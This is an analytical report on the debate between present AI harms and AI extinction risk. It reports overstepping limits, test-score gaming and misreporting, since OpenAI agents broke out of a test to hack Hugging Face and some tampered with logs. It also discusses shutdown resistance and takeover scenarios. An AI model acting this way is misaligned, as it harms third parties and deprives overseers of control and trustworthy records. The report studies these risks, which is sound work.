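Müller and Spielkamp add that protecting rights now might also protect us from catastrophe. Rights violations can weaken a democracy, which may then be unable to coordinate and so may fail to deal with an existential threat. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, and suspect that researchers neglect it because it is harder to model. They admit that it would take empirical work to show how common and serious such biases are.

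Harms we can fix and dangers we can't are harder to separate than the argument suggests. Chatbots often flatter their users and agree with them too readily, a fault called sycophancy. One likely cause is that developers train them partly on people's approval, and people tend to approve of agreement. This is a small case of misalignment, the same general type of failure as the program that ran to the coin's old position. Developers can reduce sycophancy but don't know how to remove it reliably, and it features in several of the lawsuits over suicides and delusions.

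### Who is to blame when AI does damage

Reporters often say the agents that attacked Hugging Face went rogue. Gebru objects to this kind of language, and in WIRED in September 2026 she compared the situation to a bridge collapse. Investigators of a collapse examine the design, materials and inspections instead of blaming the bridge. People at OpenAI chose to run the hacking test, built the enclosure that failed to hold the agents, and took a week to notice the breach.

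The courts may consider this. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026. Most of the claims concern ordinary users, but the states also cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face, and Iowa brings a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

Courts can already divide blame between a company and a user. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car with the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on killed a young woman, Naibel Benavides Leon. The jury assigned the other two-thirds to the driver, who had taken his eyes off the road to look for his phone, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

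The bridge comparison works well against an excuse but describes the danger less well, because a bridge doesn't hide its cracks from the inspector, whereas some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the logs. A dangerous dog might be a better comparison, since the owner is liable even though it was the dog that bit someone. We can hold OpenAI responsible for everything its agents do and still worry about what more capable agents would do.

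Liability also has limits as a deterrent. A possible $243 million judgment gives a company a reason to be careful, but a company can't pay more than it has, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue. Existing law can do a great deal about harms of the size that Williams or the Benavides family suffered, but to address the harms that Coxon fears, it would have to apply before anyone was hurt.

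### What companies gain from fear

Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that companies use the prospect of a humanity-destroying AI to say "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her. Three years earlier, *Nature*'s editors observed that industry leaders, such as tobacco and oil executives, don't usually talk about how lethal their own product might be. The editorial, which Price and Connelly answered, argued that talk of doomsday serves the companies' agenda, hinders regulation of the harms AI already does, and lets a small and fairly uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

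There are at least three suspicions here, and the evidence for them differs.

One argument for putting present harms first is that warnings of extinction are good for business. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) argues that insiders who give these warnings are telling investors that their work is supremely important. Scroll.in's review of Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* reports their view that people who promise paradise and people who predict doom share a near-religious faith in the technology. This may well be true of some executives. But in the same week that Seymour's article said the warnings hadn't hurt business, Lennard noted that AI stocks had fallen amid the latest ones.

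Gebru offers a version that is harder to test. In an interview with Duran (2026), *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, she recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. She hears a coded message in such warnings that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and the apocalypse if anyone else does. She linked the recent alarm to the share sales that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning and to the defence contracts they want, but added that the companies were now using the alarm as an excuse not to sell shares. Both claims could be true at different times, but together they explain the warnings equally well whether or not the companies sell shares.

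Critics also suspect that fear helps companies choose their own rules. Regulatory capture can mean rules so demanding that only the largest companies can meet them, or rules so weak that they change nothing. Gebru worries mainly about weak rules. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), she says that executives market their systems as superintelligent and lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. Two days before the interview appeared, Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives joined President Trump at the White House to sign a set of voluntary safety standards. Bender and Hanna had already called the voluntary commitments that companies made to President Biden in 2023 "toothless".

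That is decent evidence that the industry likes voluntary rules, but weaker evidence that it gets them through extinction warnings, because the warnings have also led people to propose rules the companies would hate. For example, Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, writes from the left in support of Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who plan a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced research until the country has a strict safety regime. Amodei himself has suggested compulsory waiting periods, although a sceptic could reply that the leading company loses least when everyone has to wait.

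Müller and Spielkamp point out that ideas can shape policy without any deal between companies and officials. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a policy adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. So people who worry about catastrophe had access to an important office, but Müller and Spielkamp don't identify any rule that came out differently as a result.

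The simplest and most robust suspicion is Lennard's, that talk of existential risk is convenient for technology billionaires whether they believe it or not. She writes that we could waste a lot of time speculating about what they really believe. She also finds the timing suspicious, because the warnings came as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms. Müller and Spielkamp explain the convenience in terms of profits, which are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. A rule about emotional manipulation or energy use, by contrast, would cost money this year. Evidence on whether the warnings have drawn attention away from such rules comes later in this report.

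None of this makes the warnings false. A doctor who sells vaccines profits when people fear measles, and measles is still dangerous. But a company's motive is a good reason to rely less on its word and more on evidence that outsiders can check. The same caution should apply to its reassurances. The eight states accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. A company could exaggerate the risk that its future models will cause a disaster while playing down the harm its current model is doing to a teenager.

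### Suicides and killings linked to chatbots

Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by 1 December 2026 a judge in San Francisco was handling 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Not every lawsuit represents a separate death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, said three suits it filed in October concerned the death of a 15-year-old and harm to mental health.

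Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. He had started using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork and photo captions. His family allege that the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he expressed suicidal thoughts. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a separate case, in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

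These families have a written record of what the chatbot told the person, which is rare in cases of suicide. If the transcripts are as the families describe them, they show a product behaving very badly. They can't show what would have happened without it. Suicide usually has several causes, and a person may turn to a chatbot because they are already in despair. A civil court can find a company liable without scientific proof of what caused the death, because the plaintiff only has to show that the company's conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in the death.

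The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to chatbots' overall effect on suicide, as a rough calculation shows. About 720,000 people a year die by suicide worldwide, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. If a billion people use chatbots and die by suicide at that average rate, close to 90,000 users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have mentioned their troubles to one. If chatbots raised the rate by just 1%, they would cause about 900 deaths a year, far more than have come before the courts, and if they lowered it by 1%, because some people found comfort or advice at a bad moment, they would prevent about 900. Researchers would need to compare similar people who do and don't use chatbots to find out which is closer to the truth.

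Killings raise a further difficulty because another person decides to commit the crime. A woman is suing OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's response that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack. A court could dismiss the case on those grounds without deciding whether the conversations made the shooting more likely.

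The San Francisco lawsuits depend largely on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can use the stricter standards of product liability law and argue that a design that puts emotional intimacy ahead of safety is defective. OpenAI says it is a service. In a similar case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed in May 2025, but the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

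Lawsuits are also a poor sample. They leave out families who never looked at the phone, couldn't find a lawyer, or live where suing an American company is impractical. The Habibs spent three months without information from Lebanese investigators before they reached American lawyers. Lawsuits also leave out anyone a chatbot talked out of suicide.

### Military targeting and autonomous weapons

The largest death tolls attributed to AI come from war, where the public evidence is thinnest. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), holds AI partly responsible for an American strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. He draws on a Bloomberg investigation. American personnel reportedly fed intelligence into Maven, an AI tool made by Palantir, and did in minutes what used to take hours. They assumed the tool would catch any errors, and it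 did not.

Marcetic also blames AI targeting for much of the destruction in Gaza. His source is +972 Magazine. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine in 2024 that a system named Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army replied that it did not use AI to identify militants and that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence.

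In both cases people chose the policy, accepted the target and fired the weapon. Armies also hit the wrong buildings before they had such tools. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed a faulty map. So not every death in a strike planned using AI should be attributed to AI. To measure its effect, we would need to estimate how many of the dead would have lived if the same army had been working without it, and nobody outside the military has the records to do that.

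Speed could raise the toll even if the software's error rate were no higher than a human analyst's. At a 5% error rate, an office that approves 10 targets a day makes one mistake every two days, while an office that approves 100 makes five a day. The error rate may also rise if officers have less time to check each name.

Autonomous weapons differ from software that recommends targets because they select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that fighters in Libya had used drones capable of this in 2020. The panel did not establish that a drone acting on its own had killed anyone. Most later cases will be similarly uncertain, because it is hard to tell from the wreckage whether a human was in control.

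Marcetic also describes a case, reported by CNN, in which an American military analyst used a chatbot in the spring of 2026 to help write a report on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft had already taken off for an operation to board the ship when officials looked into the report and called the operation off. Nobody was hurt, so the case would not add to a count of deaths, but the error could have started fighting between two nuclear powers. An unreliable tool and people's trust in it were enough to create this danger, without superintelligence or a misaligned goal.

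### Cars, hospitals and benefit offices

Road crashes leave much better records. In April 2024 the American road-safety regulator closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system appeared to have played a part. Investigators could often use data from the car to tell whether the system was on and what the driver did. The figure covers one company's system over a few years in one country, and it doesn't include crashes that driver assistance prevented. Since more than a million people die on the world's roads every year, even a small improvement in safety could save many more lives than those crashes took, but that would not excuse a company that let drivers overestimate its system.

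In a well-known American case, hospitals used software to pick out patients who needed extra help. The software judged how ill patients were by predicting their future health-care costs. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it scored Black patients as healthier than they were. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues calculated in *Science* in 2019 that correcting the fault would raise the Black share of patients offered extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is strong evidence of discrimination, because they could compare the scores with the patients' actual health. They did not count deaths. Some patients probably died sooner for lack of care, but those deaths could not be identified from death certificates.

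Errors in welfare benefits can also kill, in an even less visible way. From 2015 to 2019, an Australian government scheme known as Robodebt estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their annual earnings, and wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of them. A royal commission heard from mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after the scheme pursued them for debts. Even with unusual powers to obtain documents and question officials, the commissioners could not give a total for deaths by suicide. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so these deaths count as harm from AI only if the term covers any automated decision, not just systems that learn from data.

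### Why incident databases can't give a death toll

The total number of entries in the AI Incident Database is a poor measure of the harm AI does. An insulting chatbot, a fatal crash and a government programme that affected half a million people may each count as one entry. Contributors rely heavily on news reports, so a strange accident in California is more likely to be included than a mistaken strike in a war zone or a patient whom a hospital's software overlooked. The entries also mix findings by courts and regulators with allegations. A rise in entries may mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention.

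Even a complete list of deaths caused by AI wouldn't show whether driver assistance or a medical chatbot causes more deaths than it prevents. We would also need to count the prevented deaths, which don't make the news. I don't think anyone can currently give a defensible worldwide figure for deaths caused by AI. A few categories have minimum counts, such as the 13 Autopilot crashes. War might account for thousands of deaths or relatively few, depending on how much of each decision we attribute to the software.

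This uncertainty weakens one common argument for putting present harms first, which is that AI is already killing on a large scale while extinction is only a guess. The individual victims are certainly real, but the scale is also partly a guess.

### Harms that don't kill

Gebru, Bender and Hanna have always based their case mainly on harms other than death. Bender and Hanna write about discrimination in housing and criminal justice, management software that deprives workers of wages they are owed, and badly paid people who label disturbing material so that chatbots can avoid it. Many of these fall on people who were already poor or heavily policed. The people affected would give up a lot to avoid these harms, and some of the damage can last for decades. For example, someone wrongfully arrested may lose a job, and a surveillance system built for one purpose remains available to the next government.

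Bender and Hanna also wrote that language models have no understanding and no ability to reason, and compared them with enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that give random answers to questions. This part of their case no longer holds up well, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face don't fit that description. But very little of their argument depends on it, since a landlord's screening software can be unfair however capable it is.

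The journalist Kelsey Piper argues that more capable AI would make present harms worse. This seems clearly right for some harms. A more persuasive chatbot could have a stronger hold on a lonely teenager, and a better targeting system would let an army strike more often. Other harms might shrink. More accurate face recognition would have spared Robert Williams his arrest, but it would also let police track everyone in Detroit without error.

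Someone can take present harms very seriously and still not put them first. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, a bigger sacrifice than signing a statement would have been, and he still ranks extinction as the greater danger. His decision to act against one harm didn't settle which was worse, and that depends partly on how believable the extinction scenario is.

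## The case that the extinction scenario is too weak to carry the argument

For AI to kill everyone, several things would have to happen, and critics have disputed most of them. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that AI systems would want enough power to endanger humanity. Gary Marcus doubts that even a hostile superintelligence would manage to kill everyone, and researchers at RAND, an American think tank, tried to work out how hard that would be. Others expect AI to spread slowly, or expect people to have plenty of chances to stop it. None of these objections has to be conclusive, because partial doubts about each step combine to make the whole scenario less likely. Someone who gave each of three steps an even chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would put the whole scenario at one in eight.

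### Wanting some power and wanting all of it

Carlsmith's argument needs AI systems to seek power over people, and the usual reason for expecting this is that power would help with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people tend to run together:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
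- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, with existentially catastrophic results.

Only the third claim supports a prediction of disaster, but most defences of instrumental convergence argue for the first. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even fewer people would want to rule the world, partly, he thinks, because most of us find the idea unappealing.

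In the earlier example of the month-long project, disabling the off switch raised the system's chance of finishing by up to 10 percentage points. Suppose the system also dislikes defying its operators, and would give up a 20-point chance of finishing to avoid doing so. It would then leave the switch alone, even if it could disable it undetected. But if the chance of a shutdown rose from 10% to 50%, that dislike would no longer be enough to stop it. So a lot depends on which values training produces and how strong they are.

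People who expect extinction usually argue that training will produce misaligned systems, which will then seek power. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that it would let them lose control to get it.

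Thorstad doesn't think the standard examples show anything that severe. In one, researchers rewarded a program for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. In another, a program that learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. These were simple programs with crude goals, whereas language models have learned a great deal about what people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that, when asked to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

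That is thin evidence. A model's description of what it would do in an imaginary case is a poor guide to what it will do when it has tools and a target, and a system with terrible aims would have good reason to give the same answer. Thorstad makes this last point when he discusses how hard bad goals are to detect. He finished his paper in June 2026, a month before about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents could almost certainly have explained why it is wrong to break into another company's computers, but they had a use for what was inside and broke in anyway. The bank comparison is therefore less reassuring than it was.

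Still, the agents were trying to get a better test score. The attack is good evidence for Goal Pursuit in capable modern systems, so nobody can now dismiss the problem as a quirk of toy programs. But it is very weak evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because nothing the agents did required them to accept, or even consider, the permanent disempowerment of humanity. The events of summer 2026 weaken Thorstad's evidence about language models more than they weaken his central distinction.

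His third claim may also be stronger than the pessimists need, since a takeover wouldn't require a wide range of agents to want one. If developers released 1,000 independently trained systems, each with a 0.1% chance of having catastrophic values, the chance that at least one had them would be about 63%. Most AI agents are copies of a few models, so there are far fewer independent chances for this to happen, and the well-behaved systems could help stop a bad one. But if the exceptions could do serious harm, it wouldn't be enough for most systems to be safe.

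### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. The best-known results come from a 2021 paper by Alex Turner and four colleagues. They defined a position's power as how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible sets of rewards, not counting the reward for the position itself. They proved that positions with more options tend to have more power, and that the best plan usually keeps options open.

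In a simplified case, a patient agent must settle permanently in one of four states, three active and one off. If four different rewards are assigned to the states in every possible order, the off state gets the highest reward in a quarter of the orderings, so the agent does best by avoiding shutdown in the other three-quarters. With 99 active states and one off state, avoiding shutdown is best in 99% of the orderings. Turner and his colleagues proved a more general version, for agents that move through a network of states and may care less about later rewards. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that the best plans tend to involve gathering resources and leaving less for everyone else.

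Thorstad accepts the proofs but disputes what follows from them. His first objection is that resistance to shutdown would make a hostile AI harder to stop but doesn't show that an AI would be hostile. An agent that resists shutdown might be trying to cure a disease or save the whales. "Power" in the theorems means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and an agent can have plenty of that without taking anything from us. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even reduce an AI's options, because it would leave the AI with fewer agents to interact with.

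His next objection replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large group of states that the agent can move between but never leave, and in which it only counts sheep. In the simplified case, with three active states and six sheep-counting states, the highest reward lands in Dreamland in two-thirds of the shuffles. By the logic of the theorems, most agents would go there voluntarily, and we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states is not a good way to predict what a clever agent would do.

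Finally, Thorstad asks why we should care about the shuffles. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1, and robbing, blackmailing and murdering her at −100, −150 and −500. If we shuffle those four numbers, a crime gets the highest value three-quarters of the time. That doesn't mean he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, or that he is lucky not to be one, because he didn't get his values at random from his upbringing. AI systems don't get theirs at random from training either.

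This last objection is the most damaging. A defender can reply, as Carlsmith does in one version, that training selects only for behaviour developers can measure, and that many different sets of values, including dangerous ones, could produce the same good behaviour in tests. This reply is serious, but it depends on facts about training, which the theorems don't model. Thorstad concludes that showing AI will seek dangerous amounts of power requires substantial assumptions about how developers build and train it. Studying real agents is a better way to test those assumptions than proving more theorems about hypothetical ones.

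### How would everyone die?

Marcus grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence wants to take over and that we can't unplug it. He published his post two days after Coxon's resignation thread, by which time CNN's Anderson Cooper had interviewed Coxon about whether humanity might be gone within five years. Marcus defended Coxon against attacks on his character and found the thread useful for understanding what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. But he saw little reason to believe that these people understand much outside their technical field. He complained that they imagine a war between humans and machines but seem to know nothing about how wars work. He called Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt so far to explain how AI could wipe us out, but still found that explanation weak and unconvincing.

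Marcus's objection is narrower than the title of his post suggests. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that Marcus expects AI to cause deaths and considers the White House's reliance on self-policing inadequate. Briefly's 2023 news story *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* quotes his example of how AI could contribute to a nuclear war, in which people use it to cause chaos in financial markets, the United States wrongly blames Russia, and the two sides escalate. About extinction he said, "I don't know," and he rejects the step from a terrible war to the death of every human being.

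RAND's 2025 study examined that step in more detail. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill us using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, not whether it would want to. A disaster that left survivors able to rebuild didn't count.

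The team expected that some people would survive if an AI fired every nuclear weapon, and that they might rebuild. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them. Even if the AI aimed them all at the places with the most to burn, the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland either.

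The team worried more about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached, and an AI could spread it around the world quickly. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had cut themselves off.

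Ordinary global warming wouldn't be enough to cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth for people to live. An AI would have to arrange this production without international monitors stopping it.

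The hypothesis found little support, since two of the three routes remained possible, though extremely difficult. Vermeer concluded that it isn't absurd to say AI could kill everyone, but added that none of this could happen by accident. An AI would have to set out to cause extinction, control the relevant weapons or factories, win people's help and hide its actions for long enough, and keep going after society had collapsed.

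The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no lethal aim and no control over weapons or factories, and they depended entirely on computers that people kept running. They did better at concealment, at least for the week it took OpenAI to notice the breach. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the international report led by Bengio concludes more broadly that today's systems can't make humanity lose control. They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Agents made visible progress on some of these in 2026, but none of that progress bears on how an AI would reach people in every isolated village.

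The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) argues, against RAND, that an AI could take control without first killing everyone. Conquerors don't normally kill everyone in a country. In 1940 the Netherlands, which had 9 million inhabitants, surrendered after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that won control by frightening, bribing or deceiving people could kill everyone later, by any method and at any speed. The organisation, which works to raise awareness of existential risk, also asks why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three methods chosen by RAND's researchers, who are much less intelligent than it would be.

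At the Rotterdam ratio, about a million deaths would be enough to subdue the whole world. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could occupy it. Other nations fought on, and the Germans were gone within five years. An AI would need its own equivalent of that army, and the only one the reply identifies is hired or deceived humans. The reply acknowledges that the scenario is speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it, which is what bothers Marcus.

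The reply is stronger when it cites RAND's full report, which treats as serious the risk that AI could cause a nuclear war by deceiving the officials who can order a launch or by taking control of nuclear systems without permission. RAND ruled out nuclear war only as a cause of extinction. A disease that killed more than 8 billion people and spared 800,000, or about one in 10,000, would not meet RAND's test for extinction either. The difficulty of killing everyone is therefore a strong objection to the claim that everyone will die, but it offers very little reassurance about catastrophe. A partial loss of control, in which an AI or its users held some weapons or infrastructure for a few weeks, could kill millions while meeting only one of Vermeer's requirements for extinction, access to the means.

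### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think it is a mistake to picture a sudden contest between people and a superior machine. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that it will change society over decades, as earlier inventions did. They use "normal" in a sense that doesn't mean unimportant, since their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet.

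"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into a product, getting people to adopt the product, and spreading it through society. The first can happen quickly while the others stay slow. One example is Epic's software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been detecting what doctors already knew. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators make them more so.

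AI also learns more slowly where mistakes do harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Even harmless uses take time to spread. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electric power took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them.

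If this is right, people will have years to discover an AI system's faults before they put it in charge of anything that could kill millions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience to drastic attempts at prevention. Their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), describes resilience as being able to react quickly to unforeseen effects instead of trying to predict or prevent every harm. For example, better pandemic surveillance, which Vermeer also recommends, would help against a virus designed with AI as much as against one that jumped from a bat. Resilience costs money, however, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that governments have been reluctant to pay for it.

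Some critics accept the economic argument but reject the conclusion. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on a personal blog, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but says this is the wrong question to ask about a technology that might change what it means to be human. A similar point applies to lethal risk, because slow adoption limits only what people invite AI to do. A hospital may take ten years to buy an AI system, but that delay wouldn't stop an AI agent from breaking into the hospital's computers.

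The Knight First Amendment Institute essay was weakest on this point. It treated risks as arising mainly when people use AI, so rapid progress in the laboratory didn't matter much in itself. But the Hugging Face attack came out of a test. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and evaluation, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also concede that they underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking, because they hadn't allowed enough for how uneven its abilities are.

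They still support much of the rest. They blame OpenAI for the attack, want the law to make companies clearly liable for what their agents do, and believe that known methods of control would have prevented it. They want the extra money to go mainly into controlling agents (limiting what agents can reach and watching what they do), which they expect to achieve more than further work on agents' goals. They reject the assumption that an escaped agent is catastrophic in itself. They consider hacking unusual because agents can do it without human help, and they want defences against other particular dangers, such as biological and military ones, instead of against "rogue AI" in general.

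They also think that the events of 2026 supported what they call the continuity hypothesis. Dangerous behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, and the public reaction was fierce. This is a fair point, and many people who fear a sudden leap had said we might not get this sort of gradual warning.

But we only know about the incidents that somebody detected. If better agents had covered their tracks, they wouldn't be in the sample, so the sample will always make agents look worse at hiding than they are. A run of clumsy, visible failures would therefore reassure us less each year as agents improved, though this doesn't mean that any agent has succeeded in secret. Kapoor and Narayanan say that control can keep up with capabilities only if companies and governments invest enough in it, and they don't claim that today's methods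 will work indefinitely. That condition makes their position closer to Amodei's than the word "normal" suggests.

### Chances to intervene

Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism assumes that people will use the time they have. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a common argument of this kind, which they call the checkpoints argument. Before a superintelligence could kill us, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it access weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to switch it off. People could intervene at any of these points, so the disaster is avoidable.

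The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that the way to deal with an evil and unstoppable computer was "don't build one." Blake Richards and three other researchers argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on us for electricity, chips and repairs, and would try to preserve us much as we should want to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice AI exterminating them and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was worried about existential risk himself, though mostly from people misusing AI.

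Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints offer little protection. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, deceive people into helping it and hack into military networks. It could also copy itself to many places and become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos. But this reply works partly by definition, because anything far better than people at planning, persuasion and everything else would get past our defences. The reply is much less convincing for a system that is brilliant at hacking but mediocre at running a chip factory, and AI systems so far have been uneven in this way.

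The dependence argument is a stronger objection to the death of everyone than its critics allow. RAND independently concluded that an AI would have to manage without people to cause extinction. An AI that killed us before it could maintain its own power supply would soon stop working, so a system that planned ahead would wait. But needing some people wouldn't necessarily stop an AI from killing many others. People depend on plants for oxygen and have still cleared a great deal of forest. A superintelligence might need a few million technicians, but it wouldn't need all 8 billion people.

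The remaining checkpoint is the decision not to build a dangerous system. It works only if people recognise the danger in advance and then agree to stop, and Swoboda and colleagues doubt that they will do either. New models have often had abilities that their developers didn't predict, and tools for inspecting a model can give plausible but wrong explanations. They also point out that no leading AI company joined the pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023. Companies that wouldn't stop when relatively little money was at stake are unlikely to stop when there is far more.

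Three years later the record is slightly better. Anthropic has delayed a training run by six weeks, and some executives who kept going in 2023 now call for everyone to slow down. Developers can pause at the checkpoint, but so far none has done so for long.

Competition matters more than the number of checkpoints. If five checkpoints each had a 50% chance of failing, for unrelated reasons, all five would fail only about 3% of the time. If they all failed for the same reason, because every company and government feared falling behind, the chance would be close to 50%. Pinker and Schmidt are right that there are many places to stop, but they give little reason to think that the pressure that gets people past the first will be gone by the fifth.

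The July 2026 website break-in partly answers Schmidt's question about noticing. People noticed it after a week, and the agents hadn't gone on to do lasting damage. A week's delay would have been less tolerable if the agents had got into the controls of a chemical plant instead.

### The human-failings argument

Another argument, which Swoboda and colleagues call the argument from human frailty, accepts that AI could do terrible things but blames ordinary human faults. Designers are careless, users trust machines too much, and regulators are partisan or slow. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, reacting to the 2023 extinction statement, spoke of "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". On this view, AI can't threaten humanity unless people make such mistakes, so we can reduce the danger by reducing the mistakes. Since we have good reasons to do that anyway, we have little need to spend much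 on scenarios involving superintelligence.

A lot of this is sensible. The false report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship because people believed a chatbot, and better checking would have prevented that. But the conclusion is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues ask why we couldn't work on human failings and superintelligence at once, and point out that we may need to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They also find the term "human frailty" in the first step ambiguous. If it covers every bad decision by anyone, then every technological disaster comes from human frailty, and the claim doesn't help us decide what to do. If it means something narrower, such as recklessness or greed, then a disaster could happen without it, for instance when several careful teams each publish a harmless result and someone combines them.

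People may also be unable to overcome their failings well enough or soon enough. Swoboda and colleagues note that leading AI experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so completely about the danger that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Hinton fears, we may get only one chance to respond correctly, and experts still disagree about whether there is a danger to respond to.

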